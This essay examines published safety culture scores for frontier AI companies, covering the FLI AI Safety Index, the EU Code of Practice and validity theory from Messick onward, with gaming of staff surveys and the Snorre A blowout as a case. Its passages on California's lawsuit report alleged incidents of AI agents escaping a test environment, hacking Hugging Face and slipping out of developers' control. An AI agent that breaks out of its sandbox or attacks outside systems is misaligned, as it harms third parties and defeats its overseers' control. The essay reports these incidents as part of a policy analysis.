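# Published Safety Culture Scores for AI Companies: Consequential Validity, Gaming and the Effects of Measurement

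## Safety culture scores for AI companies and who uses them

A safety culture score is a number, grade or rating meant to measure how far an organisation puts safety first in practice. Hospitals, oil companies and railways have long collected such scores, mostly through staff questionnaires. Outside groups now grade frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a European code of practice treats staff surveys as one possible sign of a healthy culture. Once a score is public, or a regulator or investor acts on it, managers and employees have reasons to want it higher, and it may no longer measure what it did before.

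Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The phrase came into wide use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. If an engineer finds a fault the night before a product launch, the culture influences whether she reports it, how her manager reacts and whether the launch is delayed. Safety climate is a narrower term for employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts at work, which is what most questionnaires measure. Questionnaires can show whether staff feel able to speak up, but they are less effective at detecting assumptions that staff take for granted and would never think to mention.

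Psychologists call an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or safety culture, a construct. A measure of a construct is valid to the extent that evidence supports how people interpret and use its scores. The same questionnaire can therefore be valid for one purpose, such as helping a manager find the teams that need attention, and invalid for another, such as ranking companies in public. These terms come from psychology and older hazardous industries, and it is an assumption that they also apply to AI companies.

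### No record of catastrophes to check against

The most direct way to validate a culture score is to compare it with the outcome it should predict. A railway can compare its depots' scores with their injury rates because it has many depots and enough injuries. There are too few frontier AI developers, and too few accidents among them, to make the same comparison.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to test the scores against actual catastrophes. Suppose that each of nine companies independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a made-up figure because nobody knows the real risk. Ten years give 90 company-years, and the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 0.99 to the power of 90, or about 40%. Ten years without one would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only annual risks above about 3.3% per company. A single catastrophe would give one data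 point about one company, which could not establish that low scorers do worse in general. People also want the score in order to act before a catastrophe, so waiting for the data would defeat its purpose.

Lesser incidents are more frequent and could serve as a substitute measure, but their number depends on who counts them. In a lawsuit of November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of autonomous agents during testing. IBTimes UK, in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), pointed out that the company itself had reported these cases and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A developer that monitors its agents closely and reports candidly will have a longer list than one that does neither, so a high count alone cannot show whether controls are weak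 or reporting is good.

Only indirect evidence remains. Researchers can check whether a measure covers the right topics, whether staff answer it honestly, whether its results agree with other signs of safety culture, and how people behave once they are judged by it.

### The AI Safety Index

The closest thing to a published safety culture score for frontier AI developers is a small part of a wider report card, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For the index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the indicators have little to do with culture. They include models' results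 on safety benchmarks, the watermarking of AI output, rewards for people who find vulnerabilities, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

The institute's team gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public technical documentation, company policies, research papers and press reports. To fill gaps, the team emailed each company a survey of 35 questions on 20 April (34 according to the survey's instructions). Each company submitted a single response on behalf of the whole company, rather than having staff respond individually, knowing that the institute planned to publish every response in full. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing policy, for instance whether the policy protects contractors and to whom a whistleblower may report.

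Five companies answered the survey. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Z.ai, skipped the whistleblowing questions by ticking a box to say nothing had changed since the previous year. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company raises its score slightly just by taking part.

Seven independent reviewers then gave each company a letter grade per domain, using written descriptions of what an A or a D should look like, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute let reviewers decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. It converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get the overall score. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders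 cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, 0–10 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 | No |
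| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

This scheme covers culture in two places. Under safety frameworks, the reviewers consider a "safety-oriented culture" as one element of risk governance, using criteria that the research organisation SaferAI developed for its own ratings. Under governance and accountability, one of the four indicators concerns reporting culture.

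If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, the reporting culture indicator would make up a quarter of a sixth of the overall score, or about 4%. A company that went from the worst possible reporting culture to the best would then gain about 0.17 points overall, roughly half the distance between neighbouring grades such as C and C+. The real weight could be larger or smaller, since each reviewer chose it privately. Still, the overall grade is a poor guide to a company's safety culture, because it barely changes when that culture does.

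### The reporting culture indicator

The indicator's full name is "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The Future of Life Institute intends it to show whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that someone will deal with them. It admits six kinds of evidence:

- documented whistleblowing cases;
- the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which restrict what staff and former staff may reveal or criticise;
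- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent;
- third-party evidence of psychological safety, meaning people's belief that they can speak up without being punished for it;
- leaks of safety information;
- departures linked to the governance of safety.

The institute also describes best practice. A company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It should have had no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and few leaks. Reviewers should give evidence from those 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies get credit for reforming.

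The 70% threshold leaves open who receives the survey, who runs it and how many people reply, all of which can affect the result. If 60% of employees respond and 70% of those agree, only 42% of the workforce has said they feel safe. The employees who are most afraid may well be among those who didn't reply.

The grading sheets in Appendix A contain no staff survey for any of the nine companies, so the question hardly arises at present. The reviewers instead had press reports, court and tribunal cases, and facts about contracts. For Anthropic, the institute recorded a public renunciation of non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, support for a California law with whistleblower protections, and no known retaliation. For OpenAI, it listed earlier resignations over safety, disputes over clauses that put departing employees' equity at risk, and the dismissal in January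 2026 of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason for her dismissal. The Google DeepMind entry includes an engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting against military work, which Google denies, and a sales employee at Google's UK business who reported a manager's conduct and whose claims a tribunal judge dismissed. Meta's entry mainly concerns its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

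Some of these cases bear on whether a researcher could safely report a dangerous model. Others mostly concern workplace misconduct, and are relevant to that question only if a company that punishes one sort of complaint will also punish the other. That may be true, but the evidence in the sheets does not show whether it is.

An empty entry is harder still to interpret. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Staff there may have had no cause to complain, they may be too frightened to do so, or journalists may have paid less attention. The best-practice note has the same weakness, because few leaks may mean that managers settle concerns internally or that nobody dares to leak. A count of public scandals depends on a country's press and courts as well as on the company.

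Figures on how companies handle whistleblowing reports would be better evidence. The institute separately scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, one of which was whether the company regularly tracks what happens to reports, how often reporters suffer retaliation and whether they are satisfied with the outcome. All nine companies scored zero on this item, but some may keep such figures privately, because the institute gives a zero whenever it finds no information.

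This sort of evidence can be disputed, as events after the cut-off show. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns. A reviewer would treat the dismissals as a serious case of retaliation inside the 24-month window or as an ordinary disciplinary matter, depending on whether they believed the researchers or the company.

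The same month David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks, published an article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters's *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reported his view that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson had overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, so he was well placed to judge. But he is one person who chose to leave, and his account cannot show how common his view is among those who stayed, whereas a well-run staff survey could.

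The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". This second limitation matters more for anyone who wants to use the Index as a culture score, because even full access to every document, which would solve the first problem, would not show behaviour that nobody writes down.

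### Measure 8.3 of the EU Code of Practice

The Index can affect a company's reputation. In Europe, evidence about culture can also reach a regulator. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out one way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

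Companies that sign the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3 of the chapter. The drafters added examples of what would indicate one. One example is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year, which it can do by email. Another is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks.

Under the wording of the survey example, a survey counts as a sign of a healthy culture only if its findings are favourable. A company that asks its staff honestly and learns that half of them are afraid to speak has done something valuable, and it is probably better placed to improve than a company that never asked. Yet it has nothing to show under this example, and it would look better if it left the survey out and pointed to its annual email. A signatory that thinks about the evidence it will present before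 it designs its questionnaire therefore has a reason to prefer questions that most people will answer yes to.

Legally, that reason is fairly weak, because a bad survey result is not a breach by itself. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The Code's signs of a healthy culture are examples, so a signatory can rely on some and ignore others. Samwald and colleagues also state in the Code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

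But the Commission, the regulator behind the Code, does have enforcement powers, with a start date of 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include requests for information, access to models and model recalls. Signatories also agree to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their systemic risk management, so that they can prove adherence when the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, asks. The drafters count governance measures, including Measure 8.3, as part of that risk management. A staff survey that a company relies on could therefore reach an official who also has a say in whether its model stays on the European market.

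The public might never see the evidence about safety culture that companies produce under the Code. Signatories agree to publish, where necessary, a summary of their safety framework and of their reports on individual models, with sensitive commercial material removed. Samwald and colleagues do not include survey results in that commitment, and EU confidentiality rules cover what a company sends to the AI Office. The culture evidence could therefore have high stakes and a very small audience, nearly the reverse of the Index.

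### California's suit against OpenAI

A US lawsuit has brought an AI company's culture into dispute without any safety culture score. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In a statement quoted in CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack predictable and blamed it on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety and accountability.

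OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said the company takes seriously misalignment, the tendency of AI systems to act against their developers' intentions, and pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the passages that the press quoted, Pusateri talked about models and did not address the charge, which was about people and priorities.

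The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that its conduct amounts to a public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and, as IBTimes UK reported, a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation. No court has ruled on these claims. They concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public, so the state could presumably win without proving anything about OpenAI's culture in general, and could lose even if Bonta is right about that culture.

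The claim about misleading statements is the most relevant to culture scores. The Associated Press reported Bonta's argument that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. A company that advertised a high culture score would be making another statement about its safety. It might cite the score in its defence, and a prosecutor might compare the score with the company's conduct. A plaintiff could also seek an unflattering internal survey as proof that managers knew of a problem. Both possibilities are conjecture, since no culture score appears in the reported allegations, but they give a company's lawyers some reason to prefer that nobody runs a survey.

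Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The newspaper also reported the office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

### Who uses the scores now

Journalists are the most visible users. When the previous edition of the Index appeared in December 2025, the Los Angeles Times article *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025) opened by asking whether AI companies were keeping humanity safe and answered that readers should not bet on it. The reporter explained that the grades were based on 35 indicators, public materials and a company survey, but a casual reader takes away a C+ for OpenAI and Anthropic and a D for Meta. OpenAI told the newspaper that safety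 was core to how it builds and deploys AI, and Google DeepMind described its approach as rigorous and led by science. Their replies are modest evidence that a published score has some influence on companies.

Outside assessors could produce better safety culture scores, but they are not producing any yet. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would carry out assessments inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on models, training runs and monitoring systems, but not on staff culture.

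The terms of access would not suit a study of culture either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Such restrictions may be tolerable for testing a model, but a study of whether staff are afraid of management could hardly rely on conversations that have to go through management.

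A published staff survey would fill part of the gap, but no frontier AI developer is known to have published one, and the Future of Life Institute had none to give its reviewers in June 2026. The only survey used in the Index is still the one that companies filled in about themselves.

So far, only the press and regulators use safety culture scores. An insurer might one day ask for a score before covering a developer, or an investor might treat a falling score as a warning of lawsuits. Companies now have little to lose from a poor grade in a nonprofit's report, but they would have much more to lose if the grade affected their insurance or investment.

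## Consequential validity: when the effects of a score count against it

A score may no longer mean the same thing once insurance or investment depends on it. This is a question of validity, and the most influential framework for answering it comes from educational testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the effects of using a score are part of the evidence about what it means.

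Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and do with it. Scores depend on the questions, the people answering and the setting, so he called validity "an evolving property" that researchers have to keep checking. He wrote mainly about schools and employment, but he meant the theory to cover judges' ratings and scores for whole institutions as well as tests of individuals. It therefore applies to the letter grades of the AI Safety Index as well as to staff surveys.

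He divided the evidence for validity into six aspects:

- **Content:** whether the questions are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts.
- **Substantive:** whether respondents go through the mental process that the designers assume, such as recalling how a manager reacted to the last complaint, instead of ticking the polite answer.
- **Structural:** whether the way answers combine into a score matches the way the construct works. A simple average lets good safety training make up for a fear of speaking up, which may not be how accidents happen.
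- **Generalizability:** whether the score keeps its meaning across groups, settings, tasks and times.
- **External:** whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct and differs from measures of other things.
- **Consequential:** what values the score implies, and what actually happens, or could happen, when people use it.

Messick saw these as parts of one judgement and objected to "consequential validity" as the name of a separate type of validity. People still use the phrase as shorthand for the consequential aspect.

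Messick's scheme does not require any single kind of evidence. Researchers who cannot compare scores with outcomes, for instance because the samples are too small, can rely more on the other aspects of validity, as long as the evidence as a whole makes a compelling argument. Anyone validating a culture score for frontier AI developers has to do this, because they cannot compare scores with outcomes.

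### When a bad effect counts against validity

The consequential aspect covers good and bad effects, intended or not. For Messick, a bad effect counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a regulator publishes culture scores and a company with a low score loses customers. If the company's culture is poor, the score was right, and whether customers should punish the company for it is a policy question. Messick described two kinds of measurement fault that could cause such a loss.

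Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out important parts of the construct. A questionnaire might cover whether staff feel able to report faults but not whether managers ever delay a launch because of them. A company whose staff feel able to report faults would then score well even if its managers never delayed a launch in response.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, and it can make a score too high or too low. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece, so their scores are too high. A company that rehearses the survey questions with its staff has the same advantage. Another company may score too low because its employees answer in a second language, or come from places where people criticise employers freely. Such differences make international rankings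 suspect, because a fair comparison requires a score to measure its construct equally well in each group or setting, as Messick (1998) argued in *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use*.

Applying the test means tracing the harm to its cause, which takes a second source of evidence. For example, an investor might drop a company that scored 55 and keep its money in a rival that scored 75. If independent interviewers then found equally frightened staff at both, and learned that the rival had coached its employees, the first company would have lost its funding because of construct-irrelevant variance. If the interviews confirmed the difference, it would have lost its funding because of its culture. Messick thought that every assessment suffers from both faults to some extent, so a fault has to be large enough to explain the harm.

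Messick worried most about unfairly low scores, which makes sense for exams, where a mistake harms the candidate. An unfairly high score is more dangerous when measuring safety culture, because the harm falls on the public and the company has no reason to complain.

### Washback

Language testers use the term washback for the effect of a test on what people teach and practise. If an exam rewards essays, teachers set more essays. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, pointed to a large body of research on high-stakes school tests which found that teachers shifted teaching time to the tested subjects and to exercises that imitated the test format, and that scores rose by more than the pupils' learning justified.

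Washback can also be good. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, argued that assessing safety culture in the oil and gas industry directs attention to how everyone from leaders to front-line workers thinks, feels and acts. They thought it probably matters little whether an assessment captures culture itself or related things such as communication and leadership, as long as people are working on them. This is a good reason to carry out an assessment, but a company may benefit a great deal from discussing its survey even if the resulting score is useless to outsiders who want to compare companies.

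What a survey leaves out also affects washback. If a question covers whether staff know about the whistleblowing hotline, managers will advertise the hotline, which is useful, but they have no new reason to check what happened to the people who called it. Managers can therefore neglect topics that the questions underrepresent. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become uninformative once rewards or punishments depend on it, describes the extreme case.

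### The dispute over consequences

Few testing experts deny that consequences matter, but they disagree about whether consequences are part of validity. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept in the title of a 1997 paper. The same year, William Mehrens complained that Messick's followers were confusing the quality of a measurement with the wisdom of the decisions based on it. The journal editorial *On Consequential Validity* recounts his medical analogy, in which taking a patient's temperature is separate from deciding on a treatment. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug may still have had an accurate temperature reading.

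The analogy fits some misuses of a culture score well, but an employee may well change her answer if an honest one would endanger her company's funding, whereas a patient's temperature does not depend on whether he would lose his job over a fever. Mehrens could accept this and still hold his position. He would say that the answers have become inaccurate, and that we can describe this ordinary measurement fault without putting consequences into the definition of validity.

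Denny Borsboom and two colleagues went further in 2004. Their definition, which Shepard quotes, requires only that the attribute being measured exists and that differences in it cause differences in the test's results. They accepted that this covers less than older definitions, since a test can be valid in their sense without being reliable, unbiased or good at predicting anything. Gregory Cizek, another critic, separates validating what a score means from justifying what people do with it. He thinks that both are necessary and that they cannot be combined.

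Shepard replied that testing experts have spent decades teaching courts, officials and parents to care about validity, and that these audiences take a valid test to be one fit for its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests disadvantaged Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. Showing that they measured intelligence would not have been enough. Shepard thinks it would mislead these audiences to keep the word "validity" but narrow its meaning without telling them.

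She also objected that Borsboom's definition ignores scores with several causes. If people can raise their intelligence test results by practising similar questions, then both intelligence and practice affect the score, and she thought an evaluation of validity should address that. But she did not want validity to cover everything about a test. She excluded its price, for example, but included pupils' unfamiliarity with the computer they take it on, because that changes their scores.

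The critics are right that it helps to keep the problems apart, because they need different remedies. Better questions can fix a bad questionnaire, but they won't stop an executive from punishing staff for an accurate result. Shepard is right about how people hear the word "valid", since a regulator who is told by a consultancy that its culture survey is valid will assume it is valid for regulating. A consultancy that names the use it tested would satisfy both sides. According to *On Consequential Validity*, test developers rarely look at consequences, and the idea has aroused little enthusiasm in occupational testing, the field closest to safety culture surveys.

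### Kane's validity argument

Critics also complain that Messick's version of validity requires more evidence than anyone could collect. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, offered a way to set priorities. The evaluator lists every claim that a particular use of a score depends on, then tests those that are most important and most open to doubt.

Kane's example, as Shepard describes it, is an algebra test that a college uses to send students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. It also assumes that the high scorers would not have done better in calculus if they had taken the remedial course too. If they would have, the college has no reason to sort students by score. This last assumption is about the effects of using the test, so for Kane consequences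 are part of what the college already claims when it uses the test. That is a fairly direct answer to those who see consequences as an addition from outside.

The same can be done for culture scores. Suppose a regulator wants to inspect AI developers more often if they do badly in a staff survey. The plan depends on at least these claims:

1. The people who answer include those whose work and decisions affect safety.
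2. They answer candidly, although they know that the regulator will see the result.
3. The questions cover what happens when safety conflicts with a launch.
4. The company's score reflects something that its staff share.
5. Differences between companies come from culture and not from language, size or coaching.
6. Extra inspections help low scorers more than they would help high scorers.

The claim that respondents answer candidly is probably the weakest, because they have an obvious reason not to. The claim about coverage is nearly as weak. Shepard advises evaluators who can run only one or two studies to test the most significant claims rather than use whatever data are at hand. A culture survey's publisher will usually have plenty of data on how well the questions correlate with one another. These correlations are easy to produce but provide almost no evidence of candour, because employees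 who all give the approved answers will also produce consistent data.

The method's weakness is that it depends on whoever writes the list. Messick warned that the argument may be incomplete or aim at the wrong target, and recommended his six aspects as a check. He noticed that Kane's own example left out the structural aspect, so strength in one part of algebra could hide weakness in another. A company that writes the list for its own survey is even more likely to leave out something awkward.

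### Whether earlier evidence carries over to a published score

Many safety culture questionnaires come with evidence that researchers collected when little depended on the results. There is a simple argument that this evidence does not carry over once somebody publishes the scores:

1. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score.
2. Publication changes what a company and its staff gain or lose by the score.
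3. People respond to these stakes in ways that move the score without changing the culture.
4. Evidence from one set of conditions supports a score in another only if nothing relevant to the score has changed.

It would follow that researchers have to validate the published score again. Each premise is open to objection.

Borsboom would deny that validity is a property of how a score is used, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that a score depends on how people choose to answer as well as on the questions. That claim is compatible with Borsboom's definition, which requires differences in culture to cause differences in scores. Publishing the scores could weaken or break that link.

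Publication may also change the stakes very little. An engineer filling in a survey may never think about it, or the stakes may have been high before publication if managers' bonuses already depended on the results. So the argument is stronger for a score that affects investment or regulation than for one that only produces a news story.

The claim that people will raise the score without changing the culture is supported by evidence from schools, not from AI companies. Managers might instead improve the culture, as most publishers hope. Or every company might inflate its score by the same amount. If three companies at 60%, 70% and 80% each gain ten points, their order stays the same, so the inflation won't mislead an investor who only wants to know which is best. It could mislead someone who relies on a fixed threshold, because the company that started at 60% would now meet the AI Safety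 Index's 70% mark. Equal inflation also seems unlikely if the companies with the worst scores have the most to gain.

Some evidence for a survey's validity still holds when the stakes rise, so it is too strict to require that nothing relevant has changed. Higher stakes give no reason to doubt experts' judgment that the questions cover the right topics. But a finding that low scores went with high injury rates depended on how candidly people answered at the time, and it may not hold once they have a reason to answer differently.

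Evidence about a questionnaire's content mostly still applies when its scores are published, but evidence about how people answer it and what their answers predict needs checking again. Until then, the published score is unproven, though not necessarily wrong.

### Three ways a culture score can do harm

A score can do harm because it is distorted, because people use an accurate score badly, or because people misread it. Suppose 45% of a company's employees feel safe raising concerns. If managers hint that the next funding round depends on the survey and 80% then say they feel safe, the score is distorted. If the survey correctly reports 45% and executives go looking for the critics, the score is accurate but using it makes the culture worse. Suppose instead that 80% really do feel safe. An insurer who concludes that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe has misread an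 accurate score, since employees who feel safe raising concerns can still build dangerous systems.

Here is how the competing definitions of validity would apply to each case:

| | Messick and Shepard | Mehrens and Cizek | Borsboom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted score | Invalid, because of construct-irrelevant variance | Invalid, because the score does not mean what it should | Invalid if culture no longer drives differences in scores, otherwise biased |
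| Accurate score, harmful use | Not invalid because of the harm alone, but the use may fail if its purpose was to improve the culture | Valid score, unjustified use | Valid |
| Accurate score, misread | Invalid interpretation | Valid for the intended interpretation only | Valid |

Everyone should count a badly distorted score as invalid. Borsboom's definition is the most lenient, because it could still count a partly distorted score as valid if culture had some influence on it. But he would call such a score biased, and a regulator needs to know about the bias whether or not the score is called invalid.

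Messick is closer to his critics on harmful use than the long dispute suggests. The executives who hunt down the company's critics are responding to a correct description of the company, so by Messick's test the harm does not come from invalidity. The two sides differ when the publisher has said that publishing scores will improve safety cultures. Shepard and Kane would treat that promise as one of the claims the use depends on, and the executives' behaviour as evidence against it.

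An accurate score can also become distorted. Once the critics have left and their colleagues have stopped speaking up, the figure of 45% is out of date. A new survey might produce a higher score because the remaining employees are afraid to answer honestly.

How far a publisher is responsible for a misreading depends partly on what it called the score. *On Consequential Validity* gives the example of a "resilience quotient", which may lead readers to think resilience is a single thing, although research suggests it has several dimensions. The label "safety culture score" may mislead in a similar way if the survey asked only about speaking up. Messick included the implications of such labels in the consequential aspect of validity, so on his account choosing a more modest name is part of making a score valid.

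### From individual answers to a company score

Unlike most exam results, a culture score describes a company rather than the individuals who answered the questions. Even good evidence that the questions measure how an individual employee sees her workplace does not show that the average measures the company's culture or climate, which people share. On a five-point scale, a company where everyone answers 3 has the same average as one where half the staff answer 1 and half answer 5. The second company has no shared view, so whoever publishes the average should first check how far employees agree.

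Averages can also hide a small group whose answers matter more than everyone else's. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If 94% of the other 950 feel safe raising concerns but only 20% of the testers do, the company's overall figure is still 90%.

*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), a study of a Dutch military helicopter squadron, used the most common answer to each question instead of the average, on the grounds that a culture consists of what most people share. It made an exception for organisations in which a minority holds substantial power, because that minority influences the culture most. The exception would apply to an AI company where a handful of executives decide when to launch a model, and neither the average nor the most common answer would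 describe those executives.

The incentives to cheat also differ when the score belongs to a company rather than a person. An exam candidate cheats for her own benefit. An employee gets no personal grade from an anonymous survey, but she may still want her company to score well because she owns shares in it, wants to protect her colleagues or dislikes seeing it in the news. Evidence from individual tests is therefore an uncertain guide to how employees will answer these surveys.

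### Snorre Alpha

The best-known comparison between a culture survey and a later disaster or near-disaster concerns Snorre Alpha, also called Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004 its operator Statoil, now Equinor, lost control of a damaged well, and gas came up around the platform. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes the sea "boiling" while helicopters took most of the 216 people on board to safety. The 35 still on board stopped the leak the next morning by pumping heavy mud into the well, when their tanks were almost empty. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

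Researchers surveyed the safety culture on the platform in 2003. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, later compared their results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues' summary of his findings, the survey results were inversely related to the investigators' conclusions.

The Petroleum Safety Authority found 28 breaches of regulations, the earliest more than a year before the blowout, and criticised poor risk assessment, too little involvement by managers and disregard for the company's own governing documents. Statoil then commissioned a deeper analysis of the causes, carried out with a research unit linked to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reported its main conclusions, including that responsibilities were unclear and that staff had not sufficiently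 welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

Construct underrepresentation could explain much of the gap. Of the 28 breaches, 21 occurred onshore during planning and seven on the platform. If the survey covered only offshore workers, it could hardly have detected bad planning onshore, however honestly they answered. A fixed questionnaire can also miss things that come out in conversation. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2012) found differences between questionnaire and interview results at Norway's national rail administration, and argued that questionnaires alone are not enough to assess a safety culture.

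The poor reception of critical questions is harder to explain this way, because whether people can object is one of the most common topics in safety surveys. Perhaps the crew knew that objections were unwelcome but gave overly positive answers anyway, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Or perhaps they were so used to the situation that they no longer noticed it. Confidential interviews in 2003 might have shown which explanation was true, but investigators can't determine this after an accident, because by then everyone knows what the right answer would have been.

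Alternatively, the survey may have been accurate and the culture may have got worse afterwards. Statoil took over the field on 1 January 2003, and the causal analysis found that it had integrated the Snorre organisation too slowly and made changes that staff did not properly understand. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blamed a culture of optimising business performance for creating the conditions for the blowout. But the platform's chief safety delegate told a newspaper that Snorre A had been driven too hard for years and that the previous owners shared the blame. If he was right, much of the problem already existed when the researchers ran their survey.

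The helicopter study is useful here because the accident happened only a few weeks after the survey. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues surveyed the squadron in September 2013, and 31 of its 76 members replied. For each of 28 items, they chose which of five descriptions best matched their workplace, without knowing which maturity level each description represented. One of the squadron's helicopters then hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Most respondents had chosen descriptions from the two highest levels for awareness of their own limitations. The researchers matched eleven of the accident investigators' findings to this topic and placed nine of them at the lowest level, for instance because the crew were irritated and distracted and did nothing about it.

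The culture is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks, and the unlabelled descriptions made it harder to pick a flattering answer on purpose. Sincere overconfidence is therefore a plausible explanation, though the 45 people who did not reply may also have held a different view. However, the researchers did the matching for this comparison themselves, and one distracted crew is limited evidence about the culture of a squadron.

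Hindsight is a problem in both cases, because investigators go in after something has failed and look for failures. Antonsen trusted the investigation more than the survey, on the grounds that an organisation has a strong motive to find the true cause of an accident and much less motive to examine itself when nothing has gone wrong. That may be so, but a thorough investigation of a platform that had not had an accident might find many breaches too. The only evidence against this comes from the company itself. Equinor says that Statoil reviewed other parts of its organisation after the blowout and did not find similar weaknesses.

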